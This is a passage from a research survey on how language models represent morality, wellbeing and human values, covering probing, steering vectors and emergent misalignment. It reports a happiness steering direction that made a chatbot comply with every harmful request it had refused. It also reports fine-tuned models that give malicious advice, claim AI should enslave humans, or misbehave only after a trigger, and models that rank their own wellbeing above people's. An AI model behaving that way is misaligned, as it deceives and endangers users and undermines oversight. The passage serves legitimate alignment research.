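If the axis reflects what people value, it should stay the same across languages or vary in the ways that cultures differ. Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Multilingual Language Models Capture Differing Moral Norms?*, repeated the procedure with XLM-R, a model trained on many languages. Its scores in English, Arabic, Czech, German and Chinese correlated at 0.80 to 0.85 with the ratings from the earlier study and at 0.92 to 0.98 with one another. This agreement doesn't establish a shared moral sense, because this version of XLM-R had learned from translated sentence pairs to give a sentence and its translation nearly the same embedding. That training would produce the agreement whatever the speakers of those languages believe.

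The group's follow-up, *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (2022), used a version trained on similar sentences in all five languages but never explicitly on matched translations. Agreement between languages fell to between 0.78 and 0.95, and agreement with people ranged from 0.74 in Czech to 0.86 in English and Chinese. When XLM-R had no training on sentence meaning, averaging its token embeddings gave scores with almost no relation to people's ratings. So the axis also depends on how a model has learned to summarise a sentence.

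Film subtitles revealed cruder problems. XLM-R gave the German for "I'll strangle you!" a score of 0.90, near the top of the scale for good actions. It rated "Pures Gift" (pure poison) at 0.65, probably because *Gift* looks like the English word for a present. In English, "Traitors like you!" scored 0.72, perhaps because of the words "like you". The models also handled negation poorly. When the researchers gave them a standard questionnaire on moral attitudes, the answers differed by language, but the differences did not match those between people in Germany, the Czech Republic, the United States and China.

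This gap persists in newer models. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) compared 13 models in six languages and found that their moral judgements diverged substantially between languages, although the reasoning behind them was more alike. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) says it is still an open question whether a moral vector computed from English text can steer a model working in another language.

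### Ranking situations by how pleasant they are

Another part of ETHICS concerns a person's wellbeing. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted a function $U$ that gives each situation a number, with $U(s_1) > U(s_2)$ whenever people find $s_1$ more pleasant than $s_2$. Crowdworkers wrote short scenarios and ranked them from the viewpoint of a typical person in the United States. In one pair, somebody eats something that looked sweet but was sour, an apple in one scenario and a laundry capsule in the other. Other workers ranked the scenarios again, and the researchers discarded sets with substantial disagreement, leaving about 23,000 pairs.

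Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, asked how much of this ranking a model learns from ordinary training on text. They computed embeddings for the scenarios, kept only the first $k$ principal components, and fitted a classifier of the same form as the probe described earlier to the difference between the two scenarios' component scores. When $k = 1$, the labels determine only which end of the axis is the pleasant one and where to put the threshold.

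The classifier ranked 73.9% of test pairs correctly using a single component from OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, which represents a text with 1,536 numbers. Guessing would get 50%. BERT-large had reached 74.6% after Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model on the labelled training pairs. The near tie surprised Freire and colleagues, but BERT-large was an older model, so the comparison mostly reflects how much general training had improved. Labels still helped, raising the best accuracy to 81.8% when the classifier could weigh 300 components. Another team had already reached 88% by prompting GPT-4 for its judgement.

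As with the moral verbs, the choice of examples implicitly guided the result. Freire and colleagues acknowledge that a dataset built to vary in pleasantness will tend to have pleasantness among its largest differences.

They also compared models of different sizes in four families. With 300 components, a larger model never did worse on average than a smaller one in its family, but with one component it sometimes did, notably among Microsoft's DeBERTa models. Larger models evidently held more of the relevant information, but not always along the axis where their embeddings varied most. This gives reason to doubt that progress in AI will by itself produce a cleaner single axis.

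### Reading the axis and pushing along it

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, used the same data to test the hidden states of a chatbot, LLaMA-2-Chat-13B. Using directions in those states, they identified the more pleasant scenario 81.0% of the time and scored 85.0% on the commonsense-morality part of ETHICS. They had to put each scenario inside a prompt written for the concept, and accuracy on the pleasantness task dropped greatly without it.

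They then tested whether the model uses the direction for anything. They computed it in five ways, including the methods described earlier and subtracting the representation of "Hate" from that of "Love". They cut 250 scenarios off halfway and had the model finish them while they pushed its representations along the direction or against it. They also deleted the direction and checked whether accuracy fell.

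Logistic regression gave the most accurate reading, but strengthening or suppressing its direction changed the model's behaviour little or not at all. The "Love" minus "Hate" direction worked well for reading and steering, but deleting it did no noticeable damage. The mean difference did best across the three tests, which fits what Sadeghi and Becker later found for truthfulness and sentiment. One weakness is that the finished scenarios were judged by a sentiment classifier, which measures how cheerful a story is, and a story can be cheerful even if the people in it are not well off.

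The morality reading was also sensitive to wording. When used as a monitor, it flagged a model's plans to threaten children with a gun, but it also reacted to the words "use the gun" in harmless text. Zou and colleagues conceded that it might not track intent. Using it to control a model had a modest effect. When they trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2-Chat away from immorality and power-seeking and had it play 30 text adventures, its immorality score fell from 100.2 to 93.5, with almost no loss of game reward.

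### What a model prefers

All the labels so far came from people, or from examples that people had chosen. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted directions to the choices of the models themselves. They wrote 500 short outcomes, from receiving a kayak to a devastating asteroid impact, and asked 23 language models again and again which of two they would prefer. To turn the answers into numbers, they assumed that the utility of each outcome varies from one question to the next around a mean $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2$. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, the model chooses $x$ over $y$ with probability

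$$p_{xy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

If the means are one unit apart and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time.

Larger models fitted this scheme better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$. Mazeika and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ from a model's hidden states as it read one outcome on its own. The probes became more accurate with scale, and came close to the accuracy of a fit with separate free parameters for each outcome. So before a large model sees the alternative, its hidden states already hold much of the information needed to predict its choice.

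Such a probe looks just like one trained on the ETHICS pairs, but it estimates what the model will pick, while the ETHICS probe estimates how pleasant a situation is for a typical person. The two will often agree, since a chatbot trained to be helpful generally prefers less poverty to more. They differ where the model's choices are not what people would want. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. A model could represent exactly how bad an illness is for the patient and still choose this way.

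The exchange rates came from GPT-4o's answers, not from its activations, and they magnify small differences. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utility of $N$ units of a good $X$ with the curve $U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$. For two goods with the same slope $a$, the quantities that balance are in the ratio

$$\frac{N_X}{N_Y} = e^{(b_Y-b_X)/a}$$

so a gap of $2.3a$ between the curves is enough for a rate of ten to one. The curve also makes the step from one life to two worth as much as the step from one million to two million, which few people would accept as a principle.

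The newest measurement of this kind is *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), which fits probes to the choices that Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B make between pairs of tasks. The resulting vector tracks the models' preferences as they change with prompts and situations, and its readings reverse sign when a prompt gives the model an evil persona. The reversal is good evidence that the vector represents the model's current preferences rather than human wellbeing. A competent villain still knows what hurts people, so a representation of human wellbeing should stay the same when the model plays one. Steering along the vector also changes which tasks Gemma picks, though an earlier account of the work, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, called the effect weak.

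An engineer who wants an AI to serve human wellbeing could therefore fit an accurate probe that measures something else. Mazeika and colleagues suggest changing the model's preferences instead. They fine-tuned a model to match the votes of a citizens' assembly. This reduced the model's political bias, but the citizens were language models playing people with profiles from US census data.

### One axis or several

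Measurements from 2026 count against a single moral axis. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a separate probe for each of the six concerns in Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that traces moral judgement to care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In small open models, the average cosine similarity between two of the six probes' directions was about 0.26 (an angle of 75 degrees), compared with 0.013 for directions computed in the same way for non-moral concepts.

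If every pair of the six directions had a cosine of exactly 0.26, the best single axis through them would have a cosine of 0.62 with each and account for 38% of each direction's squared length, compared with 17% if the six were perpendicular. So the models do have something like a common moral component, but most of each direction lies outside it. Reblitz-Richardson could not rule out that the common part is emotional charge in general. Each probe also fitted 2,049 parameters to only 32 pairs of sentences.

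Dilemmas did not fit a single axis any better. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on scenarios in which two concerns conflict, such as a nurse breaking protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. The directions for the two concerns explained less than half of the direction for the dilemma. The rest was specific to the conflict. Reblitz-Richardson takes it to represent the tension between the concerns but not yet a judgment about which should win, which an axis of goodness would have to include.

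*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found separable directions for the different foundations. In the closest successor to the ETHICS experiments, *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan trained probes on all five parts of the dataset in six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Probes for duty worked to some extent on questions of virtue, but probes for commonsense morality failed completely on questions of justice. The probes also relied partly on surface features of the examples' wording.

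### What everyday pairs leave untested

Even a perfect score on the pleasantness pairs would show less than the word "wellbeing" suggests. ETHICS excludes comparisons on which people disagreed, so the test covers only easy cases. Its labels also rank experiences by pleasantness, which is not the same as wellbeing. A man whose wife hides an affair from him may have a very pleasant week, and a patient kept in blissful sedation for life may have a pleasant life. An axis that ranked the sedated patient highest would be consistent with the labels.

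Ranking pairs also leaves open *how much* better one situation is than another. Suppose one function gives three situations the values 0, 1 and 2, while another gives them 0, 1 and 10. Both rank every pair correctly. But if an agent must choose between the middle situation and a coin toss between the worst and the best, the two options are equal under the first function, while the coin toss is worth five times as much under the second. Any agent that acts under uncertainty constantly faces such choices, and a function's accuracy on pairs doesn't show whether it would lead the agent to choose cautiously or recklessly.

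Accuracy on apples and laundry capsules also doesn't show how an axis behaves in situations that no crowdworker described. An experiment by Zou and colleagues gives some idea. They extracted a direction for happiness from LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, and it classified emotional scenarios very well. The chatbot refused every request in a set of harmful instructions until they added the happiness direction to its activations, after which it complied with all of them.

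## Vectors for the values in Schwartz's theory

Tests of how well the happiness direction detected emotions did not show how it would affect a chatbot's refusals. To look for such side effects systematically, researchers need a theory of how each value should affect the others. Many use Schwartz's theory of basic values, which predicts which values go together and which conflict. They compute a separate vector for each value, and some have checked whether the vectors relate to one another as the theory predicts.

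### The circle of values

Schwartz treats values as broad goals that guide people across many situations and matter more to some people than to others. Schwartz (2022) lists ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Benevolence is care for the people one knows, and universalism is care for everyone and for nature. Schwartz thinks the ten are probably universal because people everywhere need to stay alive, coordinate with others and keep the group going, and these values help them do so.

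Pursuing one value usually helps a person pursue some other values and hinders them in pursuing others. Someone who takes a job for its status is pursuing power and achievement, but may have less time for friends. Schwartz therefore arranges the values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) lies opposite conservation (security, conformity and tradition). Self-enhancement (power and achievement) lies opposite self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism). Hedonism sits between stimulation and achievement. People can hold opposing values, but they pursue them through different acts and at different times.

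The borders between values are partly arbitrary. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, liken the circle of values to the continuum of colours and divide it into 19 narrower values. Security, for example, splits into personal safety and the stability of society. An earlier study in Italy, Spain and Germany found that only valuing the stability of society predicts whether people think immigration has bad consequences. Questionnaires from 6,059 people in ten countries distinguished all 19 values and largely confirmed their order around the circle, so the circle is an approximation even for people. In *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012), Schwartz reports from findings in 82 countries that individuals differ substantially in their priorities, but the average rankings of most groups are similar.

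Schwartz's theory describes what motivates people and does not rank the motives as good or bad. Its list of values includes power over others as well as benevolence. A complete set of vectors for these values would not define an axis of goodness, because someone would still have to decide how much weight each value gets.

### Finding one value at a time

Jin and colleagues call their method Controlled Value Vector Activation (ConVA). They paired their texts to keep "security" from coming to mean digital security. Pairing helped by making the most frequent words in the positive and negative texts overlap more. In the unpaired set, 22 of the 25 most frequent words in the positive texts were missing from the negative texts' top 25. In the paired set, only 8 were missing, including "safe", "secure" and "peace", while "financial" had become common in both. Three people checked 200 of the paired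 texts, covering all ten values, and judged between 95% and 99% of them suitable.

To see which words each value vector is associated with, Jin and colleagues also put the vectors through the language model's last step, which normally turns a hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the high-scoring tokens included "perseverance" and "persistence" for achievement, "indulge", "treats" and "gourmet" for hedonism, and "compliance" and "loyalty" for conformity.

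Other lists were less convincing. The benevolence vector favoured little except forms of "volunteer" and some programming terms, though volunteering is only a small part of benevolence. For power, the only clearly relevant English word was "politician", and the list also included "however" and "lifetime". The security vector favoured "installing", which could refer to door locks or could be a trace of the digital security that the pairing was meant to remove. These vectors came from layer 31 of a 32-layer model, and ConVA does not steer the last five layers because steering them makes the text less fluent. The lists are therefore only indirect evidence about the vectors used for steering.

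To steer, ConVA makes the smallest push that brings its probe's reading up to a chosen probability $P_0$. With $w$ and $b$ as the probe's weights, the push along the value vector from hidden state $h$ is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\ln\frac{P_0}{1-P_0} - (w\cdot h + b)}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

Suppose $P_0$ is 0.9, so the logarithm is about 2.2, and $w$ has length 2. A hidden state with a probe score $w \cdot h + b$ of −1 then gets a push of 1.6, and one with a score of 3 gets none. A separate classifier turns steering off for prompts unrelated to the value.

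Jin and colleagues tested ConVA on 100 open-ended questions for each of the ten values, using GPT-4o to judge the answers. The model expressed the intended value more often with ConVA than with the other methods they tested, even when the prompt encouraged the opposite value. When asked whether to celebrate traditional holidays at the expense of modern ones, the model, steered toward tradition, called traditional holidays "a source of joy and connection". The tests examined each value separately, so they would not have shown whether a tradition vector also made the model less benevolent.

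### Values shown unprompted and on request

A model can favour tradition because of its training or because it is instructed to. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, asked whether the same internal pattern is involved in both cases. They collected 26,334 opening questions from real conversations with chatbots and had a model answer each with and without an instruction to prioritise a particular value. GPT-4o-mini marked the answers that expressed the value. The mean difference between marked and unmarked answers gave an *intrinsic* vector for answers without the instruction and a *prompted* vector for answers with it.

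The two vectors for a value pointed in partly similar directions. For each pair, Han and colleagues computed one axis for what the vectors shared and another for how they differed. When the vectors have equal length, the shared axis points halfway between them. They then plotted the ten shared axes along the two dimensions in which these axes varied most. These dimensions accounted for 72.5% of the variance, and the values clustered largely into Schwartz's four groups.

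Turning and resizing the map to fit the theoretical circle gave an $R^2$ of about 0.6 to 0.7 for the four groups. This is not a very demanding test, since the fit had only four groups to place. The arrangement of all ten values is better evidence, and it matched the theory significantly better than random arrangements did. The contrast axes showed no circle, which suggests that the meaning of the values lies mostly in what the intrinsic and prompted vectors share.

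Obedience seems to distinguish the prompted vectors from the intrinsic ones. When Han and colleagues subtracted each intrinsic vector from its prompted partner, the ten differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.476. Adding their common direction also made models follow instructions unrelated to values, such as which grammatical gender to use in a translation. A benevolence vector derived by telling a model to be benevolent therefore probably includes some general compliance.

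Prompted vectors also steer more strongly. On Schwartz's six-point questionnaire, adding them raised the model's scores for the target values by 2.44 points on average, compared with 1.86 for the intrinsic vectors. When Han and colleagues removed the part of each vector parallel to its counterpart, the prompted vectors still raised scores by 1.31 points, but the intrinsic ones raised them by only 0.23.

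The intrinsic vectors produced more varied language than the prompted ones. When steered toward achievement, the model often used "work" and "project" with the intrinsic vector, and "achievement" and "goals" with the prompted one. Some neurons specific to the intrinsic vector responded to effort and overcoming setbacks even in text that didn't name the value. This breadth may matter more than stronger steering for a value term that has to apply in unfamiliar situations.

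### Testing the circle

*Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) tested the circle in more detail and compared several ways of making the vectors. It used the 19 narrower values plus objectivity, the pursuit of truth. Each of its 26,428 examples contains a question, an answer that expresses one of the values and an answer that is neutral about it. Nearly all the examples come from a collection of arguments that crowdworkers had labelled with the values behind them, and the rest from psychological questionnaires. Language models wrote the neutral answers for the arguments. The team checked 100 generated answers by hand and found that 89% were valid.

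Twenty values spaced evenly around a circle are 18° apart. If $k$ is the number of steps between two values by the shorter way round, the theory predicts a similarity of

$$T = \cos(k \times 18^\circ)$$

Caring for people close to you and concern for everyone are neighbours, so their predicted similarity is 0.95. Values five steps apart have a predicted similarity of 0. Caring for people close to you is ten steps from dominance over other people, so their predicted similarity is −1.

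To measure the similarities, Abootorabi and colleagues subtracted the average of all 20 vectors from each one, scaled the results to length one and took the dot product of each pair. The subtraction removes whatever the vectors have in common, such as a general difference between value-laden and neutral answers. They then ranked the 190 pairs of values by predicted similarity and by measured similarity, and calculated the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

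They compared seven steering methods. Four build on how the model's activations differ between the two kinds of answer:

- CAA is the mean difference.
- SAS computes a similar difference after a sparse autoencoder, a second network, has re-expressed the activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once.
- SphericalSteer rotates the hidden state toward the mean difference without changing its length.
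- ODESteer moves the hidden state in many small steps that follow a classifier's gradient.

The other three optimise for the model's output. OPT adjusts a vector until the model gives the value's answer a high probability and the neutral answer a low one. BiPO does something similar, but also requires the vector to have the opposite effect when its sign is reversed. COLD-Steer estimates how the activations would shift after one step of training on the value's answers.

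The team averaged the change in the hidden state to get each method's vector. The table gives the rank correlations for Qwen3.5-9B before and after instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The last column shows how much the untuned model's choice of a value's answer over the neutral one increased when the team steered the model toward that value.

| Method | Built from | Correlation before tuning | Correlation after tuning | Gain on the target value (percentage points) |
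|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS | activations | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.0 |
| CAA | activations | 0.46 | 0.24 | 11.7 |
| SphericalSteer | activations | 0.40 | 0.20 | 9.4 |
| ODESteer | activations | 0.27 | 0.21 | 9.7 |
| No steering | activations | 0.22 | 0.13 | – |
| BiPO | outputs | 0.12 | −0.01 | 8.9 |
| OPT | outputs | 0.11 | 0.06 | 9.6 |
| COLD-Steer | outputs | 0.03 | −0.06 | 5.5 |

OPT and SAS were almost equally good at making the model choose the intended answer, but only the SAS vectors were arranged even roughly as Schwartz's theory predicts. A vector can therefore produce the intended behaviour without reflecting how its value relates to other values.

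For example, suppose a model has two activations, $x$ and $y$, and gives the achievement-minded answer whenever $x + y$ is above 3. If texts about achievement differ from neutral ones only in $x$, the mean difference between their activations points along $x$. But raising $y$ changes the answer just as well, so a procedure that selects a vector only by its effect on the answers might produce (1, 1) or even (0, 1). If $y$ represents tradition, both of those vectors also push the model toward tradition, and no test on achievement questions would detect it.

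On Llama-3.1-8B, the correlations were again much higher for the methods built from activations (0.31 to 0.50) than for the others (−0.05 to 0.11). But the gains were less evenly matched. CAA, SphericalSteer and SAS gained 17.6 to 19.9 points, while the three output-optimised methods gained 6.0 to 7.5. The output-optimised vectors may therefore have lacked the circle partly because they were poorer vectors overall. ODESteer is some evidence against that explanation, since it gained only 6.6 points but had a correlation of 0.31.

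### How strong the match is

A rank correlation of 0.51 means the predicted order accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the measured order. The best vectors partly follow Schwartz's circle, but most of their arrangement comes from something else.

Abootorabi and colleagues give odds of less than one in ten trillion that the best correlation arose by chance. Those odds are too low because the calculation treats the 190 pairs as independent, although they all come from the same 20 vectors. A better test would shuffle the values around the circle many times and count how often a random order fits as well as the real one. *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026) uses a shuffled circle as a control in a related task, detecting values in text.

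The examples may also have produced part of the circle. Crowdworkers could give one argument several labels, and an argument about feeding the poor might count as both caring and concern for everyone. Two vectors defined partly by the same text will resemble each other for that reason alone. Abootorabi and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on a set that favoured arguments with a single label, although about half of the arguments in it still had more than one. The correlation for SAS on Qwen fell from 0.51 to 0.31, and the correlation for CAA fell from 0.46 to 0.32.

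They attribute part of the fall to the change of sample, because the unsteered model's figure also fell, from 0.22 to 0.12. But that figure comes from the same texts, so shared texts would have inflated it too. Correlations of about 0.3 are probably a safer estimate for these two methods. The output-optimised methods stayed below 0.08, so the difference between the two families remains. It also remained when the team used fresh examples and when it paraphrased every question and answer, so the wording does not explain it.

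### Tuning, scale and a second theory

All seven methods had lower correlations after instruction tuning, which nearly every chatbot that people use has undergone. Han and colleagues still found their circle in an instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Abootorabi and colleagues describe the change as a drift in value geometry, but their measurements do not show which part of the tuning causes it.

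Larger models generally did better. With CAA, the correlation rose from 0.25 in the Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters to 0.34, 0.41 and 0.46 in those with 2, 4 and 9 billion. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it rose from 0.13 with 1 billion parameters to 0.41 with 12 billion. But the newer and more capable Gemma-4-31B reached only 0.38, less than the Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, so general ability does not guarantee a more faithful arrangement of values. Small differences between models may mean little, since the correlation for the same method and model, CAA on Llama-3.1-8B, is 0.50 in the comparison of methods and 0.37 in the comparison of models.

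The team also tried a revised version of Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts its six foundations into two families instead of arranging them in a circle. Care and equality concern individuals, while proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity bind groups together. Vectors should therefore be more similar within a family than between families. For the methods built from activations, the average cosine was 0.04 to 0.10 higher within families. For the output-optimised methods, the difference ranged from −0.03 to 0.03. This agrees with the main result, but the test is weak because it compares only seven pairs of foundations with eight others, and the worst activation-based result is about 0.01 higher than the best output-optimised one.

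### Moving one value and watching the rest

If a value vector reflects how the value relates to others, steering with it should have predictable side effects. For example, steering toward achievement should make a model more inclined toward power and less toward care for others. Abootorabi and colleagues steered toward each of the 20 values and measured the change in the model's answers about the other 19, which gave 380 effects per method. Some vectors have stronger effects overall and some values are easier to shift, so they subtracted each vector's average effect and each value's average change. They then checked whether the remaining effects were positive for neighbouring values and negative for opposing ones.

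The vectors built from activations generally had larger effects on neighbouring values than on opposing ones. The team also averaged the effects at each distance around the circle and scored how consistently they declined from neighbours to opposites, with 1 for a perfectly consistent decline. On Qwen, the activation-based methods scored 0.33 to 0.83 and the output-optimised methods scored 0.08 to 0.20. On Llama, the output-optimised methods scored below zero, meaning their effects tended to be larger on opposing values than on neighbouring ones.

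This test uses the model's answers rather than comparisons of vectors, so it is the best evidence that the geometry matters in practice. It is less clear that geometry predicts side effects better than steering strength does. Across the 14 combinations of method and model, the match with the circle correlated at 0.84 with the main measure of side effects, and the gain on the target value correlated at 0.78. With 14 cases, that difference could easily be chance.

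Systems that tailor a chatbot to its user may depend on such side effects. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, selected 152 varied profiles from the questionnaire answers of 959 people in the United States. Their system scores each user on every value relative to that user's own average. For each request, it multiplies these scores by each value's relevance to the request (0, 0.5 or 1) and steers toward the two values with the highest products. For example, if a user scores 1.2 on tradition and 0.8 on freedom of action, and the relevance is 0.5 for tradition and 1 for freedom of action, then freedom of action ranks higher, with a product of 0.8 compared with 0.6.

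The system steers toward only two values because adding more vectors weakened each one's effect and made the text less coherent. Poole and Jahanbakhsh expect Schwartz's circle to make up for this limit, since a push toward one value should also favour its neighbours and weaken its opposites. They can rely on this only if the vectors have those side effects, and the vectors in *Steering Geometry* had them only in part.

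Steering the model toward the chosen values while also naming them in the prompt produced answers that matched users' profiles better than describing the user's full profile or demographic group did. Self-enhancement values, such as power and achievement, were the hardest to bring out. In a sample of 10,000 opening requests to chatbots, a quarter of those seeking personal advice involved a conflict between values.

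### The same vectors in other languages

Vectors for Schwartz's values also work in languages other than the one they came from. Han and colleagues applied their English vectors to versions of the questionnaire in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean. Averaged over these languages and English, the prompted vectors raised scores by 2.21 points, slightly less than the 2.44 for English alone.

In *Same Values, Different Languages?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead used values from a Chinese framework and computed vectors from Chinese text. The framework has 12 values: prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony for the nation; freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law for society; and patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendliness for individuals. It does not say which values conflict, so Xu and colleagues used Schwartz's theory to find opposing values. Prosperity, in the sense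 of national economic and military strength, had no direct counterpart in Schwartz's theory.

A language model wrote dilemmas on topics taken from the newspaper *People's Daily*, each with one choice that upholds the value and one that gives it up. Human reviewers removed about a quarter of them, leaving 14,400. Translations brought the total to 86,400 in six languages.

Some models' answers depended on the language. Mistral-7B scored 63.6 for agreement with the value-upholding choices in Chinese, but 88.1 in English and 91.4 in Russian, while the two Qwen models were more consistent. Yet the vectors computed from Chinese text raised agreement in all five other languages. A model can therefore have a direction for a value that works across languages and still agree with the value-upholding choices more in one language than in another.

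The design of the dilemmas limits what these results can show about the 12 separate values. In each dilemma, the choice that gives up the value puts short-term or personal gain first, so a single direction for public spirit over self-interest could raise agreement on many of the values at once. Comparing the vectors with one another, as *Steering Geometry* does, would show how much they differ.

### Concepts that lie on curves

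Most of these methods push in a straight line, which works poorly for concepts that the model represents along a curve. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the hidden states for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages, which formed a loop for the days of the week.

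They also measured how much the model's predictions differed from one answer to another. These differences correlated with distances along the curve in representation space at 0.99 for weekdays and 0.999 for people's ages. The correlations with straight-line distances were only 0.89 for weekdays and 0.36 for ages.

Steering along the curve moved the model's prediction from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to later days. Steering in a straight line cut across the loop and made the prediction jump between non-adjacent days. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* notes that some of the tokens predicted along the straight path were not days.

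In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) looked for curvature in concepts closer to values: power-seeking, wealth-seeking, self-awareness and corrigibility. They trained small networks to learn the surface on which the hidden states lie, and compared distances along that surface with straight-line distances. The surface distances were often much longer, though how much longer varied by concept. The measure may overstate the curvature, because it also lengthens paths through regions where the networks' outputs differ, which tends to happen where examples are scarce.

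Curved steering usually had a larger effect than a straight push on multiple-choice questions. In a small Llama model, it raised the probability of power-seeking answers by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for a straight push. The straight push did slightly better on corrigibility in that model, at 21 points to 17. In Phi-3.5-mini, curved steering raised the probability of corrigible answers by 93 points and a straight push raised it by only 2. Results for tone were mixed. In the Llama model, a straight push toward rudeness worked more than three times as well as a curved one.

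When Raval and colleagues clustered the corrigibility examples, each cluster had its own best direction, and the single overall vector was a compromise between them. They tested only models with up to 4 billion parameters. In *Steering Geometry*, the methods that rotate the hidden state or move it along a path matched Schwartz's circle no better than the plain mean difference. Abootorabi and colleagues note that reducing these movements to single vectors may have put those methods at a disadvantage.

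Schwartz's circle also makes it harder to give a model several values at once. On an ideal circle of unit vectors, the average of two vectors at an angle $\theta$ has length $\cos(\theta/2)$. This length is 0.99 for neighbours, 0.71 for values a quarter-turn apart, and 0 for opposites. An equal mixture of caring and dominance would therefore leave the model unchanged, whereas a person who holds both values can act on one at home and the other at work.

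## The direction shared by models that turn broadly bad

Researchers computed vectors for Schwartz's values by first choosing the values and then collecting examples of each. Another direction was found by accident. Fine-tuning a language model (training it further on a smaller set of examples) to give one narrow kind of bad answer can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects too. This effect is called *emergent misalignment*. Much of the change seems to run along a single direction in representation space, and some people have taken that direction for the model's own axis of good and evil.

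### Insecure code and its side effects

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues report that they came across the effect while studying whether a model can report the habits it picks up in training. They had fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. When they asked the model whether it was aligned with human values, it answered no, so they decided to test whether that was true.

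The training data consisted of 6,000 ordinary programming requests, each answered with code that had a security hole, such as one that lets an attacker run commands on a database. The answers didn't mention the hole or express any wish to do harm. Yet after this training, the model's answers to questions unrelated to programming sometimes included malicious advice, deception or claims that AI should enslave humans.

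In control experiments, training on secure code did not cause broad misalignment, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. When a model learned to write insecure code only after a trigger, it misbehaved elsewhere only when the trigger was present. Even training on numbers with bad associations, such as 666, caused some misalignment. Betley and colleagues concluded that the training data has to contain hidden malicious intent.

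The rate of misalignment also depends on the name given to the speaker. Betley and colleagues repeated the training on a base model, which has learned to continue text but not to act as an assistant. The rate was 58% when the model's turns were labeled "Assistant" and under 6% when they were labeled "User_2". After training on secure code, both rates were below 3%. Fine-tuning seems to have changed how the model writes one character, the assistant, much more than how it writes speakers in general.

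### How often it happens

In the usual test, the model answers eight open-ended questions many times. A second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) gives the original rates of misaligned answers as roughly 20% for GPT-4o, 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

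One critic objected that the team did not describe how it chose the questions that produced the 20% figure. On a second set, which the team had fixed in advance, the same GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 5.7% of the time, hardly more than the 5.2% for a GPT-4o trained merely to accept harmful requests. The rates were also higher when the models had to answer in Python code, which made the test more like the training data. The Qwen model's rate was 4–5% on both sets of questions.

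*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate of misalignment changes substantially when the same answers are scored with a different judge or threshold, and that the rate doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but that this was largely due to a difference in the length of the training answers. When the answers were similar in length, the model could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

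The effect's existence is less doubtful than its size. Drake and Eberstadt repeated the experiment on the Qwen Coder model and found that 16 of 400 answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, and none of 400 after training on secure code. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the effect under many other conditions, including reinforcement learning on reasoning models.

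### One direction in several models

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) wanted training data that produced the effect more reliably. They had GPT-4o write harmless questions on a subject such as medicine, each with a correct answer and a subtly wrong one. Other datasets contained risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports. Every model they tested, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, became misaligned after training on the bad answers and still wrote coherently.

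They then took the mean difference between a model's activations on its misaligned answers and on its aligned ones. For a model with 14 billion parameters, this gives a vector of 5,120 numbers. Adding the vector to the original model's activations made it give the same kinds of bad answer. They also tried *ablation*, which removes whatever part of a hidden state lies along the direction. With $\hat v$ for the vector scaled to length one, ablation replaces each hidden state $h$ with

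$$h - (\hat v \cdot h)\,\hat v$$

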